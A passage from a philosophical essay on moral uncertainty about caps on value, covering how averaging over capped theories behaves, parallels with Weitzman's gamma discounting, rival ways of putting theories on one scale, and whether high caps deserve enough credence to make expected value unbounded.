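The curve also depends on how each theory levels off. Suppose that, on each theory, the value of the next unit falls exponentially, from 1 at the start to e^(−λx) after x units. The number λ is the theory's saturation rate. Its cap is 1/λ, so low saturation rates mean high caps. Now suppose that the person's credence over λ follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, with shape k and scale θ. The average value of the next unit is then

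(1 + θx)^(−k).

The value of the next unit falls exponentially on every theory, but its average across theories falls only as a power of x. Theories with high saturation rates soon contribute very little, so the average depends more and more on theories with low rates.

Adding up these values gives V(x) = [1 − (1 + θx)^(1−k)]/(θ(k − 1)) when k is not 1, and V(x) = ln(1 + θx)/θ when k is 1. V(x) has a ceiling of 1/(θ(k − 1)) if k is above 1 and no ceiling if k is 1 or less.

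The average saturation rate, k × θ, does not determine whether V is bounded. Suppose this average is 1. If the person is certain that the rate is 1, 1,000 units are worth 1. If the person is uncertain and k is 2, the same 1,000 units are worth about 2, and V can never exceed 2. They are worth 6.9 if k is 1 and 44 if k is 0.5, and V has no ceiling in either case.

The shape k determines how much credence lies near a saturation rate of zero. For small λ, the credence in rates below λ is roughly proportional to λ^k, so the credence in caps above c falls roughly like c^(−k), and k again acts as the tail exponent. Any distribution that behaves this way near zero, not just the gamma, gives a slope that eventually falls like x^(−k). This result is the counterpart, for weights near zero, of another theorem of Karamata's, which Hazra states for weights at very high values.

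With k and θ both equal to 1, V is again ln(1 + x), so the same curve can come from one spread of credence over abrupt caps and a different spread over exponential ones. Light's uniqueness result applies only when every theory has an abrupt cap. To recover the credences behind a logarithmic curve, someone would need to know both that it came from doubt about caps and how each theory levels off.

### The same formula for uncertain discount rates

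Economists know this formula from valuing costs and benefits in the distant future. At a constant discount rate r, a pound in t years is worth e^(−rt) pounds now. If the rate is uncertain, they can average these values over the possible rates. The single rate that would give the same average starts at the mean of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest as t grows. The economist Martin Weitzman took this approach in 1998, and *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) restates the result.

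The mathematics is the same as for exponential saturation. The discount rate corresponds to the saturation rate, years to units of good, and the present value of a pound in year t to the value of the next unit after t units. The falling discount rate also has a counterpart, because as the amount of good grows, the theories with the lowest saturation rates, and so the highest caps, come to determine what another unit is worth.

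*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001) uses a survey of 2,160 economists to build a numerical example. It finds that even if every economist believes in a constant discount rate, the wide spread of opinion makes the effective rate decline significantly over time. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom 2014) fits a gamma distribution to the positive responses, with shape 2.54 and scale 1/63.08. The resulting effective rate is 4.00% for a horizon of one year, 2.41% for a hundred years and 1.27% for four hundred.

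The fitted distribution has a shape above 1, so the total value of a steady stream is finite. A pound a year for ever is worth about £41 under this distribution, compared with about £25 at a constant rate equal to the mean. If someone's credence over saturation rates followed the same distribution, her average would also be bounded, with a ceiling about 65% higher than if she were certain of the mean rate.

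One reason for caution about the parallel is that, as Freeman and Groom point out, the economists might have been expressing ethical views or forecasting future interest rates. A larger sample doesn't reduce disagreement over ethics, but if the answers were forecasts, each is evidence about the same unknown number, so combining them narrows the uncertainty. Even if all the responses contained only as much information as twelve independent forecasts, the four-hundred-year rate would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. Someone who based her own credence on a survey asking philosophers for saturation rates would face a similar choice. If she treated their answers as independent estimates of one moral truth, her credence would be much narrower than the spread of answers.

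The other reason concerns the averaging itself. Gollier (2016) argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference within the standard discounted-utility framework generally supports gamma discounting. This objection doesn't apply directly to caps. Discounting puts a price on future money, and the correct price depends on how rich people will be when it arrives. With caps, the quantity being averaged is value itself, and anyone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness should average it. But they still have to decide how much a unit of value on one theory counts relative to a unit on another.

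Weitzman's later model shows how much such weights can matter. In its main example, the discount rate has a gamma distribution with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%, which gives a shape of 4. Weitzman then gives extra weight to the cases with low rates, because people are poorer in them and an extra pound matters more to them. The reweighting reduces the exponent from 4 to 1, so a pound in t years is worth 1/(1 + 0.015t) pounds now. This raises the value of a pound a year for ever from about £22 to infinity, even though the original distribution gives only about a 1 in 200 chance that the rate is below 1%. Changing the scale used to compare capped theories can shift the exponent in the same way.

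## Putting theories with different caps on one scale

The calculations so far assume that the first unit of good has the same value on every capped theory, but the theories don't require this. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, if a theory fixes only how differences in value compare, we can multiply all its values by a positive number, or add a constant, and the new numbers represent it just as well. On a theory with a cap of 10 units, we can score the first unit at 1 and the cap at 10, or the first unit at 0.1 and the cap at 1. Someone certain of that theory will make the same choices either way, but someone who averages over several theories has to choose one set of numbers for each, and her choice affects how much each theory counts.

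### The 2^n ladder on two scales

The common-unit scale gives the first unit the same value on every theory. The common-range scale instead divides each theory's values by its cap, so every theory's values run from 0 for nothing to 1 at the cap. The average across theories then can't exceed 1, however slowly the person's credence falls off as the caps get higher.

The caps of 2^n, each with credence 1/2^n, show how much the choice of scale matters. When every cap counts as 1 and the amount of good is 2^k, the theories that have reached their caps contribute their combined credence, 1 − 1/2^k. On each theory with a higher cap, the good is worth only a fraction of that cap, and together these theories contribute (1/3)/2^k. The average is therefore 1 − (2/3)/2^k, compared with k + 1 on the common-unit scale.

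| Units of good | Average, common-unit scale | Average, common-range scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.833 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.958 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 0.9993 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 0.9999994 |

Suppose she can have 1,024 units for certain or a 60% chance of 1,048,576 units. The gamble is better on the common-unit scale, where it is worth 12.6 and the sure thing is worth 11. It is much worse on the common-range scale, where it is worth 0.6 and the sure thing is worth almost 1.

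The difference is starker with only two theories. Suppose someone is equally confident in a cap at one solar system's worth of flourishing and a cap at a billion galaxies' worth, which is about 10^20 times higher. She can secure one solar system's worth or gamble it for a chance at a billion galaxies' worth. She should gamble if the chance is better than about 2 in 10^20 on the common-unit scale, but only if it is better than about 50% on the common-range scale.

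### Scales in between

We can also weight theories in intermediate ways by multiplying the values on a theory with cap c by c^(−β). Setting β to 0 gives the common-unit scale, and setting it to 1 gives the common-range scale. The theory's rescaled cap is c^(1−β), and the proof that linked a bounded average to a finite expected cap still works with c^(1−β) in place of c. If no original cap is below 1 unit, the average is bounded if and only if the expectation of C^(1−β) is finite.

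With caps of 2^n, the nth theory adds 2^(−βn) to this expectation. The sum is infinite when β is 0, but it is 1/(2^β − 1) for any positive β. The ceiling is 1 when β is 1, about 2.4 when β is 0.5, 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 144 when β is 0.01. So even a very slight tilt against high caps gives this expectation a ceiling. Caps of 4^n need a stronger tilt, with β above 0.5.

If S(t) has a power-law tail that falls like t^(−α), the weighting adds β to the exponent, so the weighted value of the next unit falls like x^(−(α+β)) and the average is bounded if α + β is more than 1.

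Each theory affects the average only through its credence multiplied by its weight. On the common-range scale, the person with caps of 2^n gives the nth theory a credence of 1/2^n and a weight of 1/2^n, so the product is 1/4^n. Someone else might use the common-unit scale and have credence 3/4 in a cap of 2, 3/16 in a cap of 4, 3/64 in a cap of 8, and so on. Her products are all three times as large, so her average is too, and the two people rank every gamble identically. They do so even though the first takes high caps quite seriously but counts each unit for less if the cap is high, while the second doubts that the cap is high. An argument that high caps deserve substantial credence therefore can't show that the average is unbounded unless it also specifies a scale.

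### The two-envelopes problem

In the classic two-envelopes puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a naive calculation seems to show that you should swap whichever envelope you hold. Averaging over caps can likewise make each of two options seem better than the other. Suppose someone has equal credence in caps of 1 unit and 100 units, and compares 1 unit for certain with a 10% chance of 100 units. The gamble is a tenth as good as the sure unit if the cap is 1 and ten times as good if the cap is 100, so on average it is 5.05 times as good. But the sure unit is ten times as good as the gamble if the cap is 1 and a tenth as good if the cap is 100, so on average it is also 5.05 times as good as the gamble.

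The first calculation uses the common-unit scale, which holds the value of the first unit fixed, so the sure unit is worth the same on both theories. This makes the high cap dominate. The second uses the common-range scale, which holds the total fixed and makes the low cap dominate. The gamble has the same value on both theories on this scale because it is worth a tenth of the cap on either one.

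Brian Tomasik describes this problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on Reducing Suffering. In his example, we must choose between a button that spares one human from pain and a button that spares two elephants. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and we are split evenly between counting each animal equally and weighting it by its number of neurons. If we fix the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or 1/2, for an average of 1.25. If we instead fix the value of helping the elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1.25 on average.

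Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when we are unsure about facts, but not when we are unsure about morality. If we know how we value pleasure but not how much pleasure an elephant feels, a single value function covers all the possibilities, and we can average the values it gives. If we are unsure which value function is right, we can multiply either one by a thousand without changing any choice it supports, but doing so can reverse which option has the higher average. He prefers to avoid averaging and divide resources through bargaining between the rival views.

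The same contrast arises with caps. Suppose a relief worker doesn't know whether 10 or 1,000 hungry people are waiting at a station. Each meal she brings does the same amount of good until everyone has eaten, so the number of people caps the good she can do. Her uncertainty is factual, and the common-unit scale is plainly correct because feeding one hungry person is equally valuable however many others are waiting. The arithmetic is the same for someone who is unsure about a moral cap, but she needs a further reason to think that the first unit is equally valuable on each theory.

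Later writers disagree about how far the problem reaches. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives an example in which hedonism is equally likely to be true or false. Spending on animal welfare does 500 times as much good as spending on global health if hedonism is true, but global health does 1,000 times as much good as animal welfare if it is false, so global health has the higher expected value overall. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some ways of averaging across theories are inappropriate, but denies that this undermines one prominent project comparing the welfare of different species. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, whose writer was once very sceptical of comparing value across theories but later changed his mind, still finds that the choice of common unit can radically change the results. Fixing the value of human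 welfare tends to favour other animals more than fixing the value of animal welfare does.

### The case for a common unit

A theory that caps value at 100 units and one that caps it at 1,000 differ only in when further good stops counting, so they rank the options the same way in every choice where no outcome exceeds 100 units. It seems natural to say that the first unit also matters equally on both theories.

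Several general methods for comparing theories lead to the same conclusion. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains, Jacob Ross proposes finding two possibilities that the theories don't disagree about and using the difference between them as the common unit. Christian Tarsney instead matches theories at a source of value that both recognise, such as pleasure. Andrew Sepielli matches theories wherever they agree about the ratio between two differences in value. At small scale, capped theories of the same good meet the conditions for all three methods.

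The theories' agreement about every small choice does not prove that their units are equal. They would still rank small gambles the same way if a unit counted for twice as much on one of them. A common unit is the simplest explanation of the agreement, but it is an additional assumption.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a less direct argument that involves bads. They compare an unbounded view with one that caps good but not bad. Both views count each further bad fully and agree about every choice that involves only bads, so they plausibly agree about the disvalue of each bad. If we lower the cap towards zero, the capped view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, on which only bads matter. Utilitarianism and strict negative utilitarianism plausibly agree about the disvalue of bads, which supports giving bads the same disvalue on the capped and unbounded views.

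We can extend this reasoning to two theories with different caps. Suppose neither theory limits how bad things can get, and on both, one good makes up for one bad at small scale. If they agree on how bad one bad is, they must also agree on how good the first good is, which gives the common-unit scale.

The earlier example from Moorhouse and MacAskill splits credence equally between an unbounded view, a view that caps only good, and a view that caps both good and bad. The result depends heavily on how the views' scales are matched. If we score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each capped view. The average is about 0.53, so a guarantee of the utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

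But the worst feasible future scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the view that caps only good. To match these two views on bads, we must multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two capped views share a cap, so Moorhouse and MacAskill match them on the value of reaching it. The best feasible future now scores 10,000 on the unbounded view and still 1 on the others, while common-sense utopia scores 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others. A guarantee of the utopia is then only as good as a 0.026% chance of the best feasible future. With these illustrative figures, matching the views on bads also makes them nearly agree about common-sense utopia, as matching them on small amounts of good would.

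### Which unit comes first

Even someone who accepts a common unit needs to say where on the value curve to measure it. Forethought uses the example of a stubbed toe in the actual world, which measures the unit at the present margin. That point is close to the start of the curve if the cap is on the difference humanity makes, but may be far along it if the cap is universe-wide.

On the tanh curve, another unit of good adds only about 0.01 units of value if the universe already contains three times the cap's worth of good. On the linear view it adds 1, so we have to multiply all values on the capped theory by about 100 to make the two theories agree on what that unit adds. Theories with lower caps need larger multipliers. If the cap is abrupt and the universe has already passed it, another unit adds nothing, and no multiplier will make the theories agree.

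Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, find a similar problem in the choice between total and average utilitarianism. If the two theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, the total view decides almost every real choice that affects population size, even for someone who thinks it unlikely. The average view decides these choices if the theories are instead scaled to agree about worlds with 10^100 people. A common unit at the start of the curve is better justified for caps, because two theories that differ only in their caps agree over a whole range of small amounts, not just at one arbitrary point.

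### If theories share an independent scale

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deny that the choice of scale has to be arbitrary. As Baker describes their account, many moral theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that doesn't depend on any particular theory. For any theory and any positive number k, there is then a distinct theory on which everything matters k times as much. They call this second theory an amplification of the first.

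The right scale then depends on a person's credences. She would be unsure about both the cap C and the amplification K, and she would average K × min(x, C). For each possible cap, K affects this average only through its expected value given that cap. The common-unit scale is right if this expected value is the same for every cap, and the common-range scale is right if it is inversely proportional to the cap.

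It's hard to see how she could find out which is the case. Baker points out that a theory and its amplifications support the same choices, offer the same explanations and are about equally simple, so we can compare them only by raw intuition. The average may also not be finite. Suppose she is certain that the cap is 1 unit, but has credence 1/2 that everything matters twice as much as she assumed, 1/4 that it matters four times as much, and so on. The first unit alone then has infinite expected value. With an independent scale, she would know which quantity to average, but not how to assign credences that give a usable answer.

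### The case against a common range

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to scales that match theories on the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Someone who used such a scale would have had to cut the weight of an unbounded view to less than a billionth of its former value, even for choices whose effects she already knew. They find this absurd, because the discovery gave her no reason to think that unbounded views matter less.

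The objection also applies to high caps if we measure each theory's range over feasible outcomes. Suppose one theory has a cap of 10 units and another a cap of 10^12, and humanity's reach grows from 10^6 to 10^9 units. The lower-cap theory's range stays at 10, while the higher-cap theory's range grows a thousandfold, so each unit on the higher-cap theory counts for a thousandth as much as before.

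A scale that runs from nothing to the cap avoids this problem, because the cap doesn't depend on how large the universe is. But it has a similar problem with moral discoveries. Suppose someone who believed in a cap of 10^6 becomes convinced that it is 10^12. On this scale, the first happy life now matters a millionth as much as before, compared with keeping a promise or anything else whose importance hasn't changed, even though she has learned only that value keeps growing past 10^6.

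The common-range scale does suit someone who is sure how much it would matter to achieve everything worth achieving, but unsure whether that takes one solar system or a billion galaxies. She might think of value as completing a project, so that a higher cap means the same achievement takes more resources and each unit of resources contributes less to it. The common unit fits better for someone who thinks of value as helping individuals, because a higher cap then means that there is more worth achieving.

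### Giving theories equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for a scale on which theories with equal credence have equal influence, an idea they call the principle of equal say. They worry that otherwise a theory with very little credence could decide almost everything. In one of their examples, a person has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and the rest in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, she should hardly ever lie, even to save billions of people.

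Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for giving every theory the same variance, rather than the simplest remedy of giving every theory the same range. Variance measures how widely the values of different options spread around their average. They calculate it using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign to different options before seeing any evidence, so the scale doesn't shift as she learns about the world. They examine two ways to define an equal say for each theory and find that only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

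*Statistical normalization methods* leaves open whether this is how theories really compare, or only a fair way to treat them when they don't compare. Its authors disagree about the first possibility. They also acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that if little is at stake on a theory, we should represent it that way. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a researcher who worked with them on the problem says that, in a certain sense, the search for a principled method failed.

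We can work out how variance normalisation treats caps by specifying a prior over how much good an option produces. Suppose each option produces a known amount of good, and every choice involves the same number of options, drawn independently from the prior. Variance normalisation then divides each theory's values by their standard deviation. The table uses two priors. One spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1,000 units. The other has a heavy tail, with a 1/t chance that an option produces more than t units, for t above 1. The table gives the resulting difference in value between producing nothing and reaching the cap. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

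| Cap | Common unit | Common range | Equal variance, even prior | Equal variance, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 3,464 | 707 |

With the even prior, a cap of 10 gives a larger total than a cap of 1,000. 99% of options exceed 10 units, so with that cap almost all options are equally good. To give this theory as much variance as the others, we have to magnify the few differences that remain. Caps above 1,000 all have the same standard deviation, because they don't affect any option the prior allows. The first unit therefore has the same value on all these theories, and the average over caps of 2^n is still unbounded, but it grows extremely slowly. It is about 30 at 512 units, and the amount of good then has to double 87 times before the average rises by 1%.

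With the heavy-tailed prior, the standard deviation keeps growing, roughly like the square root of the cap, so β = 0.5 and the caps of 2^n now have a bounded average. More generally, if the chance of an option producing more than t units falls like t^(−a), with a between 0 and 2, then β is 1 − a/2, and the average is bounded if the tail exponent α for caps is more than a/2. If a is more than 2, the standard deviation levels off and the common-unit result returns for high caps. Two people with identical credences about caps can therefore disagree about whether their averages are bounded, only because they started with different expectations about the options they would face.

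This also qualifies Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that, with equal variances, the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on an unbounded view than on either of their capped views. Their example includes bads. When all options are good, the heavy-tailed prior supports the claim, but under the even prior the difference is larger with a low cap than on the unbounded view. The linear view matches a cap of 1,000 up to 1,000 units, so its total is 3.5, compared with 17.4 for a cap of 10.

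### Normalising one choice at a time

A person could instead equalise variances separately for each choice, using only the options available. This is easier, because she doesn't need a prior over every option she might face. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every statistical method of this kind can recommend cyclical choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Three capped theories are enough to produce one. Suppose a person gives each a third of her credence and can choose among three options. Option A gives a 99% chance of 1 unit and a 1% chance of 1,000 units. Option B gives a 40% chance of 10 units, and option C gives a 20% chance of 100 units.

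| Cap | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 4 | 20 |

When only two options are available, equalising the variances makes the difference between them equally large on all three theories, so the option that is better on two of the theories wins. As a result, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With a fixed scale, each option has a single average value, so the rankings can't form a cycle.

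### Baker's objection from stakes

Baker objects that statistical normalisation ignores how much is at stake on different theories. He imagines someone split evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in need and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems obvious that she should put much more effort into helping others than into leisure such as bowling. But normalising the theories gives each equal influence over what she should do.

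This objection is less damaging for caps than it first appears. Once the amount of good is certain to exceed the lower cap, further gains add no value on the lower-cap theory, so the choice depends only on the higher-cap theory, whatever the scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow one decision to have higher stakes on one theory than on another, provided that the scale covers all decisions and not just the current one. The problem arises when the theories conflict, as in the choice between one solar system and a billion galaxies. On the common-range scale, losing all of a small total is no worse than losing all of a total 10^20 times larger. If each person's flourishing matters in the same way on both theories, the scale leaves out something important.

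Baker doubts that maximising expected choiceworthiness can respond to large stakes without letting unlikely theories dominate the decision. With caps of 2^n, a small positive β would be a mathematical compromise that imposes a ceiling while still letting high caps count for more in total. But neither moral theory gives a reason to choose 0.1 instead of 0.01, and heavier tails would still have no ceiling.

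### Can we avoid choosing a scale?

One argument that unbounded theories should dominate does not require first putting all theories on one scale. Suppose you are equally confident that value is capped and that it isn't. One ticket creates a thousand units of good if value is capped, and a second creates a billion units if it isn't. The second ticket seems better. A third ticket gives a tiny chance of a vastly larger good if value is uncapped, and on the uncapped theory it is better than the second. If betterness is transitive, the third ticket is also better than the first. So apparently you should accept long shots that do good only if value has no cap.

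The first comparison already assumes a common unit across theories. On that scale, the second ticket's billion units on one theory obviously outweigh the first ticket's thousand on another. But if the first ticket's theory is capped at a thousand units, that ticket offers everything that could be worth having on that theory. On a scale that gives every theory the same total value, it could be better than the second.

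A critic could go further and deny that value can be counted the way apples can. Even if each theory let us count it, we would still need a reason to use the same units for all of them. A defender can reply that the argument doesn't need exact units, only some outcome on the uncapped theory that is clearly better than a given outcome on the capped one, such as trillions of happy people compared with a few thousand.

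This reply still requires a comparison across theories, though not a precise exchange rate. Someone who rejects the common unit can also reject the judgement about the trillions of people. That judgement is appealing because a happy person seems to matter equally whether or not value has a cap, which is also the main reason for using a common unit. The argument therefore shows what follows from the common-unit scale but gives no independent support for it.

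It also doesn't show that high caps dominate when every theory has a cap. We can repeat the comparison for any pair of caps, but each ticket yields value only if its own theory is true. A theory with a higher cap adds more to the average than one with a lower cap only if our credence in it is not too much smaller.

### Theories that value different goods

The common-unit scale requires a good that has value on all the theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* considers two theories that share no such good, because only happiness has value on one and only the cultivation of virtue has value on the other. Neither theory provides an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, so without some other basis for comparison, averaging their values would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

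If a person is unsure about the cap within each theory, she can still calculate an average value for happiness, V1(x), and another for virtue, V2(y). She needs a weight for each to combine them into w1 × V1(x) + w2 × V2(y). The formula based on a single exceedance function no longer applies to this sum, because x and y measure different things. A future with a billion times as much happiness and no more virtue is better only because the first term is larger.

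Whatever the sizes of the weights, as long as both are positive, her combined average is unbounded if either V1 or V2 is. But their relative sizes do affect what she should choose. Suppose both theories have caps of 2^n, and she can have either 1,024 units of happiness or 1,048,576 units of virtue. The first option is worth 11 × w1 and the second 21 × w2, so she should choose happiness if w1 is more than about 1.9 times w2. Her credences about where the caps lie don't determine whether it is.

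## How much credence high caps deserve

On the common-unit scale, the average has no ceiling only if the expected cap is infinite. With a power-law tail, that requires an exponent α of 1 or less, so the credence that the cap is above t must keep at least about a tenth of its value each time t rises tenfold. Someone who is 10% confident that the cap is above 1,000 units would need a credence of about 1 in 10^6 that it is above 10^8, and about 1 in 10^18 that it is above 10^20. These credences are so small that anyone modest about her grasp of ethics might think she already has them, but the decline must stay this slow forever, even at caps far beyond any amount of good she has had reason to consider.

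### Ever more extreme views

The most direct argument for such a tail adapts one that Forethought makes about how many times more valuable the most efficient use of resources is than the average use outside the top tenth. Forethought argues that it seems irrational to be 100 times more confident in a ratio of 1,000 than in a ratio of 100,000, and that the same holds for 100,000 and 10 billion. The second claim is especially demanding, because the ratio rises by a factor of 100,000 while credence falls by a factor of less than 100.

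Suppose the candidate caps are 100 units, 10,000 units, a million units and so on. If a person is never more than a hundred times as confident in one cap as in the next, each cap adds at least as much to the expected cap as the one before, so the expected cap is infinite.

In one respect the argument works better for caps than for efficiency. Forethought thinks there is very likely a limit to how much value a given amount of resources can produce. For example, if value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then physics limits how much value those resources can produce. The moral cap doesn't depend on resources, so no physical law limits how high it could be.

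Forethought's own response is to distrust the common unit and other scales that produce an infinite expectation. This is less compelling for caps, because x units of good are never worth more than x on average, even when the expected cap is infinite. By contrast, if the expected efficiency of the best use of resources is infinite, putting even one unit of resources to that use has infinite expected value. The case for a common unit is also stronger with caps, since the theories agree on the value of every small amount of the same good.

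The premise about credence is easier to question. A person with a reason to think the cap is low might well be a hundred times more confident in a cap of 100 than in a cap of 10,000. Being that much more confident in one extreme view than in another may still be irrational if nothing favours either.

### Ignorance of scale

If she has no such reason, she may not even know the cap's order of magnitude. It seems natural to give equal credence to caps between 10 and 100 units, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Her credences then also don't depend on the choice of unit. Someone who measures good in happy lives and someone who measures it in solar systems of happy lives should have the same credences about the same caps.

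Weitzman (2009) explains in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that if a prior for an unknown scale s keeps its shape when the unit changes, its density must be proportional to s^(−k) for some number k. Applied to caps above some minimum, this density gives a tail exponent of k − 1, so the expected cap is infinite if k is 2 or less and finite otherwise. Requiring the prior to keep its shape doesn't determine k, so it doesn't determine whether the expected cap is finite.

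Equal credence for every order of magnitude is a stronger requirement, and it fixes k at 1. But she can't keep spreading her credence evenly forever, and she can't work out from her ignorance where her credences should start to shrink or how quickly.

Her credence could follow a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on a cap of 1,000 units with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The expected cap would then be about 2 × 10^13 units. Her credence that the cap lies above t would fall by less than a factor of ten for each tenfold rise in t until t reached about 10^23. Around 10^12, a tenfold rise would cut it only to about a third. Ignorance of scale can therefore give her a heavy tail over a very wide range and still leave the expected cap finite.

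### Learning a spread from limited evidence

Using a bell curve assumes that she knows how wide her uncertainty should be. Weitzman's main result covers the case where the spread is unknown. In his model, the growth of consumption over about two centuries has a known mean but an unknown spread s, which an observer estimates from n observations and a prior of the form s^(−k). If growth follows a normal curve for any given spread, averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student-t curve. This curve looks almost the same as a normal curve near the centre, but its tails fall only as 1/d^(n + k), where d is the distance from the centre, whereas a normal curve's tails fall faster than exponentially.

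In the model, the value of an extra unit of future consumption rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative. The expected value of that unit is therefore infinite, no matter how many observations there are, unless something limits how low consumption can go. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. The economist William Nordhaus criticised the article, and Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009).

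The result for caps depends on whether we replace growth with the cap itself or with its logarithm. If we use the cap itself, the tail exponent is n + k − 1, and the expected cap is finite when n + k exceeds 2. If we use the logarithm, as someone who thinks about caps in orders of magnitude would, credence that the cap exceeds t falls only like a power of ln t. This is slower than any power of t, so the expected cap is infinite for every n.

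Suppose we replace her bell curve with a Student-t curve of the same centre and width, using the tail that ten observations would give if k is 1. Her credence that the cap is above 10^33 units then rises from about 1 in 10^23 to about 1 in 1.3 million.

It is hard to say what the observations would be for a cap on value, though. Weitzman interprets them loosely as the findings of scientific or economic studies, and draws on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nobody has observed the cap on value even once, so there is no sample from which to estimate a spread. The point that limited evidence can't thin a tail very much still applies, and with no evidence at all, a person's tail stays as it was at the start.

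Weitzman warns that a prior falling faster than any power of 1/s would remove the infinity, but the finite answer would then depend heavily on the details of that prior. The ceiling on an average over caps is just as sensitive to how credence is spread over them. If someone spreads her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^30 and then extends the range to 10^40, her ceiling rises by a factor of 7.5 billion. The value of a given amount of good changes much less. At 10^10 units, the same extension raises the average value per unit only from 0.68 to 0.76.

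### Doubt about the tail exponent

She might also be unsure which tail exponent is reasonable. Suppose she is 99% confident that her credence should have α = 2, which gives an expected cap of 2 units, and 1% confident that it should have α = 0.5, which gives an infinite expected cap. If she averages the two using these weights, her expected cap is infinite, and the value of x units is 1.97 + 0.02√x − 0.99/x.

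| Units of good | V if certain that α = 2 | V with 1% on α = 0.5 | Share of V due to α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 10^6 | 2.00 | 21.97 | 91% |
| 10^12 | 2.00 | 20,002 | over 99.9% |

The smallest exponent that has any credence eventually determines the tail. Her expected cap can be infinite even if she gives no credence to exponents of 1 or less. For example, it is infinite if she spreads her credence evenly over exponents between 1 and 3, because the ceiling α/(α − 1) rises so steeply as α approaches 1. V then has no ceiling, but it is only about 3.3 at 10^12 units. To keep her average bounded, she has to all but rule out exponents near or below 1.

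Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to how efficiently future people might turn resources into value. They argue that being unsure whether the distribution of efficiency has a fat tail is enough to give one's expected distribution a fat tail, and they cite Weitzman's article as an example.

Efficiency and climate sensitivity are features of the world, so we can be unsure how they are distributed, whereas the exponent α describes a person's own credence about a single unknown number. Being unsure about α means being unsure what the evidence supports, and philosophers disagree about whether such doubt should change a person's credence. Someone could keep α = 2 while admitting that she may be mistaken in thinking it the right response to her evidence. But it would be odd for that doubt to have no influence at all, especially if her only ground for α = 2 is a guess about how quickly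 credence should fall, and she nearly guessed α = 0.5 instead.

### Enormous caps with short descriptions

A different approach gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose we write caps using 32 symbols, and each extra symbol divides credence by 32. Going from 10^10 to 10^10^10 adds three symbols, so credence falls by a factor of 32,768, while the cap rises from ten billion to a number with ten billion digits. Each further "10" in the tower divides credence by the same factor but multiplies the cap by a far larger one. Credence in these high caps therefore falls more slowly than any negative power of the cap.

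*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) proves a precise version of this for agents in unknown environments. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and a computable rule sets a lower bound on each probability. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, in a sense that a computer can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

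The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. As n grows, this maximum exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new maximum, de Blanc constructs an environment that provides at least as much utility as the program's output. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't fall fast enough to offset the growth in utility. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to expected utility.

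De Blanc's theorem is about what the world might be like, but the same argument applies to caps. If every number that a program can output is a candidate cap, and a computable rule sets a positive minimum for the credence in each program's output, then infinitely many caps each contribute at least 1 to the expected cap.

Using a different language wouldn't change this result. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites the invariance theorem, which says that switching from one universal programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. Credences based on these lengths therefore change by at most a constant factor, which can't make an infinite expectation finite. But that factor can be very large. If one language takes 100 more bits than another to describe each cap above a million, those caps get about 10^30 times less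 credence relative to lower ones. A preference for simplicity therefore makes the average unbounded but doesn't determine how much any particular amount of good is worth.

It is also doubtful that we should choose caps this way. If simplicity is a reason to believe a moral theory, it favours the linear view, which needs no number, over a theory with a cap of 10^(10^10) happy lives. Few people would think a cap became more probable because someone invented a shorter way to write it.

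### Why the cap might be low

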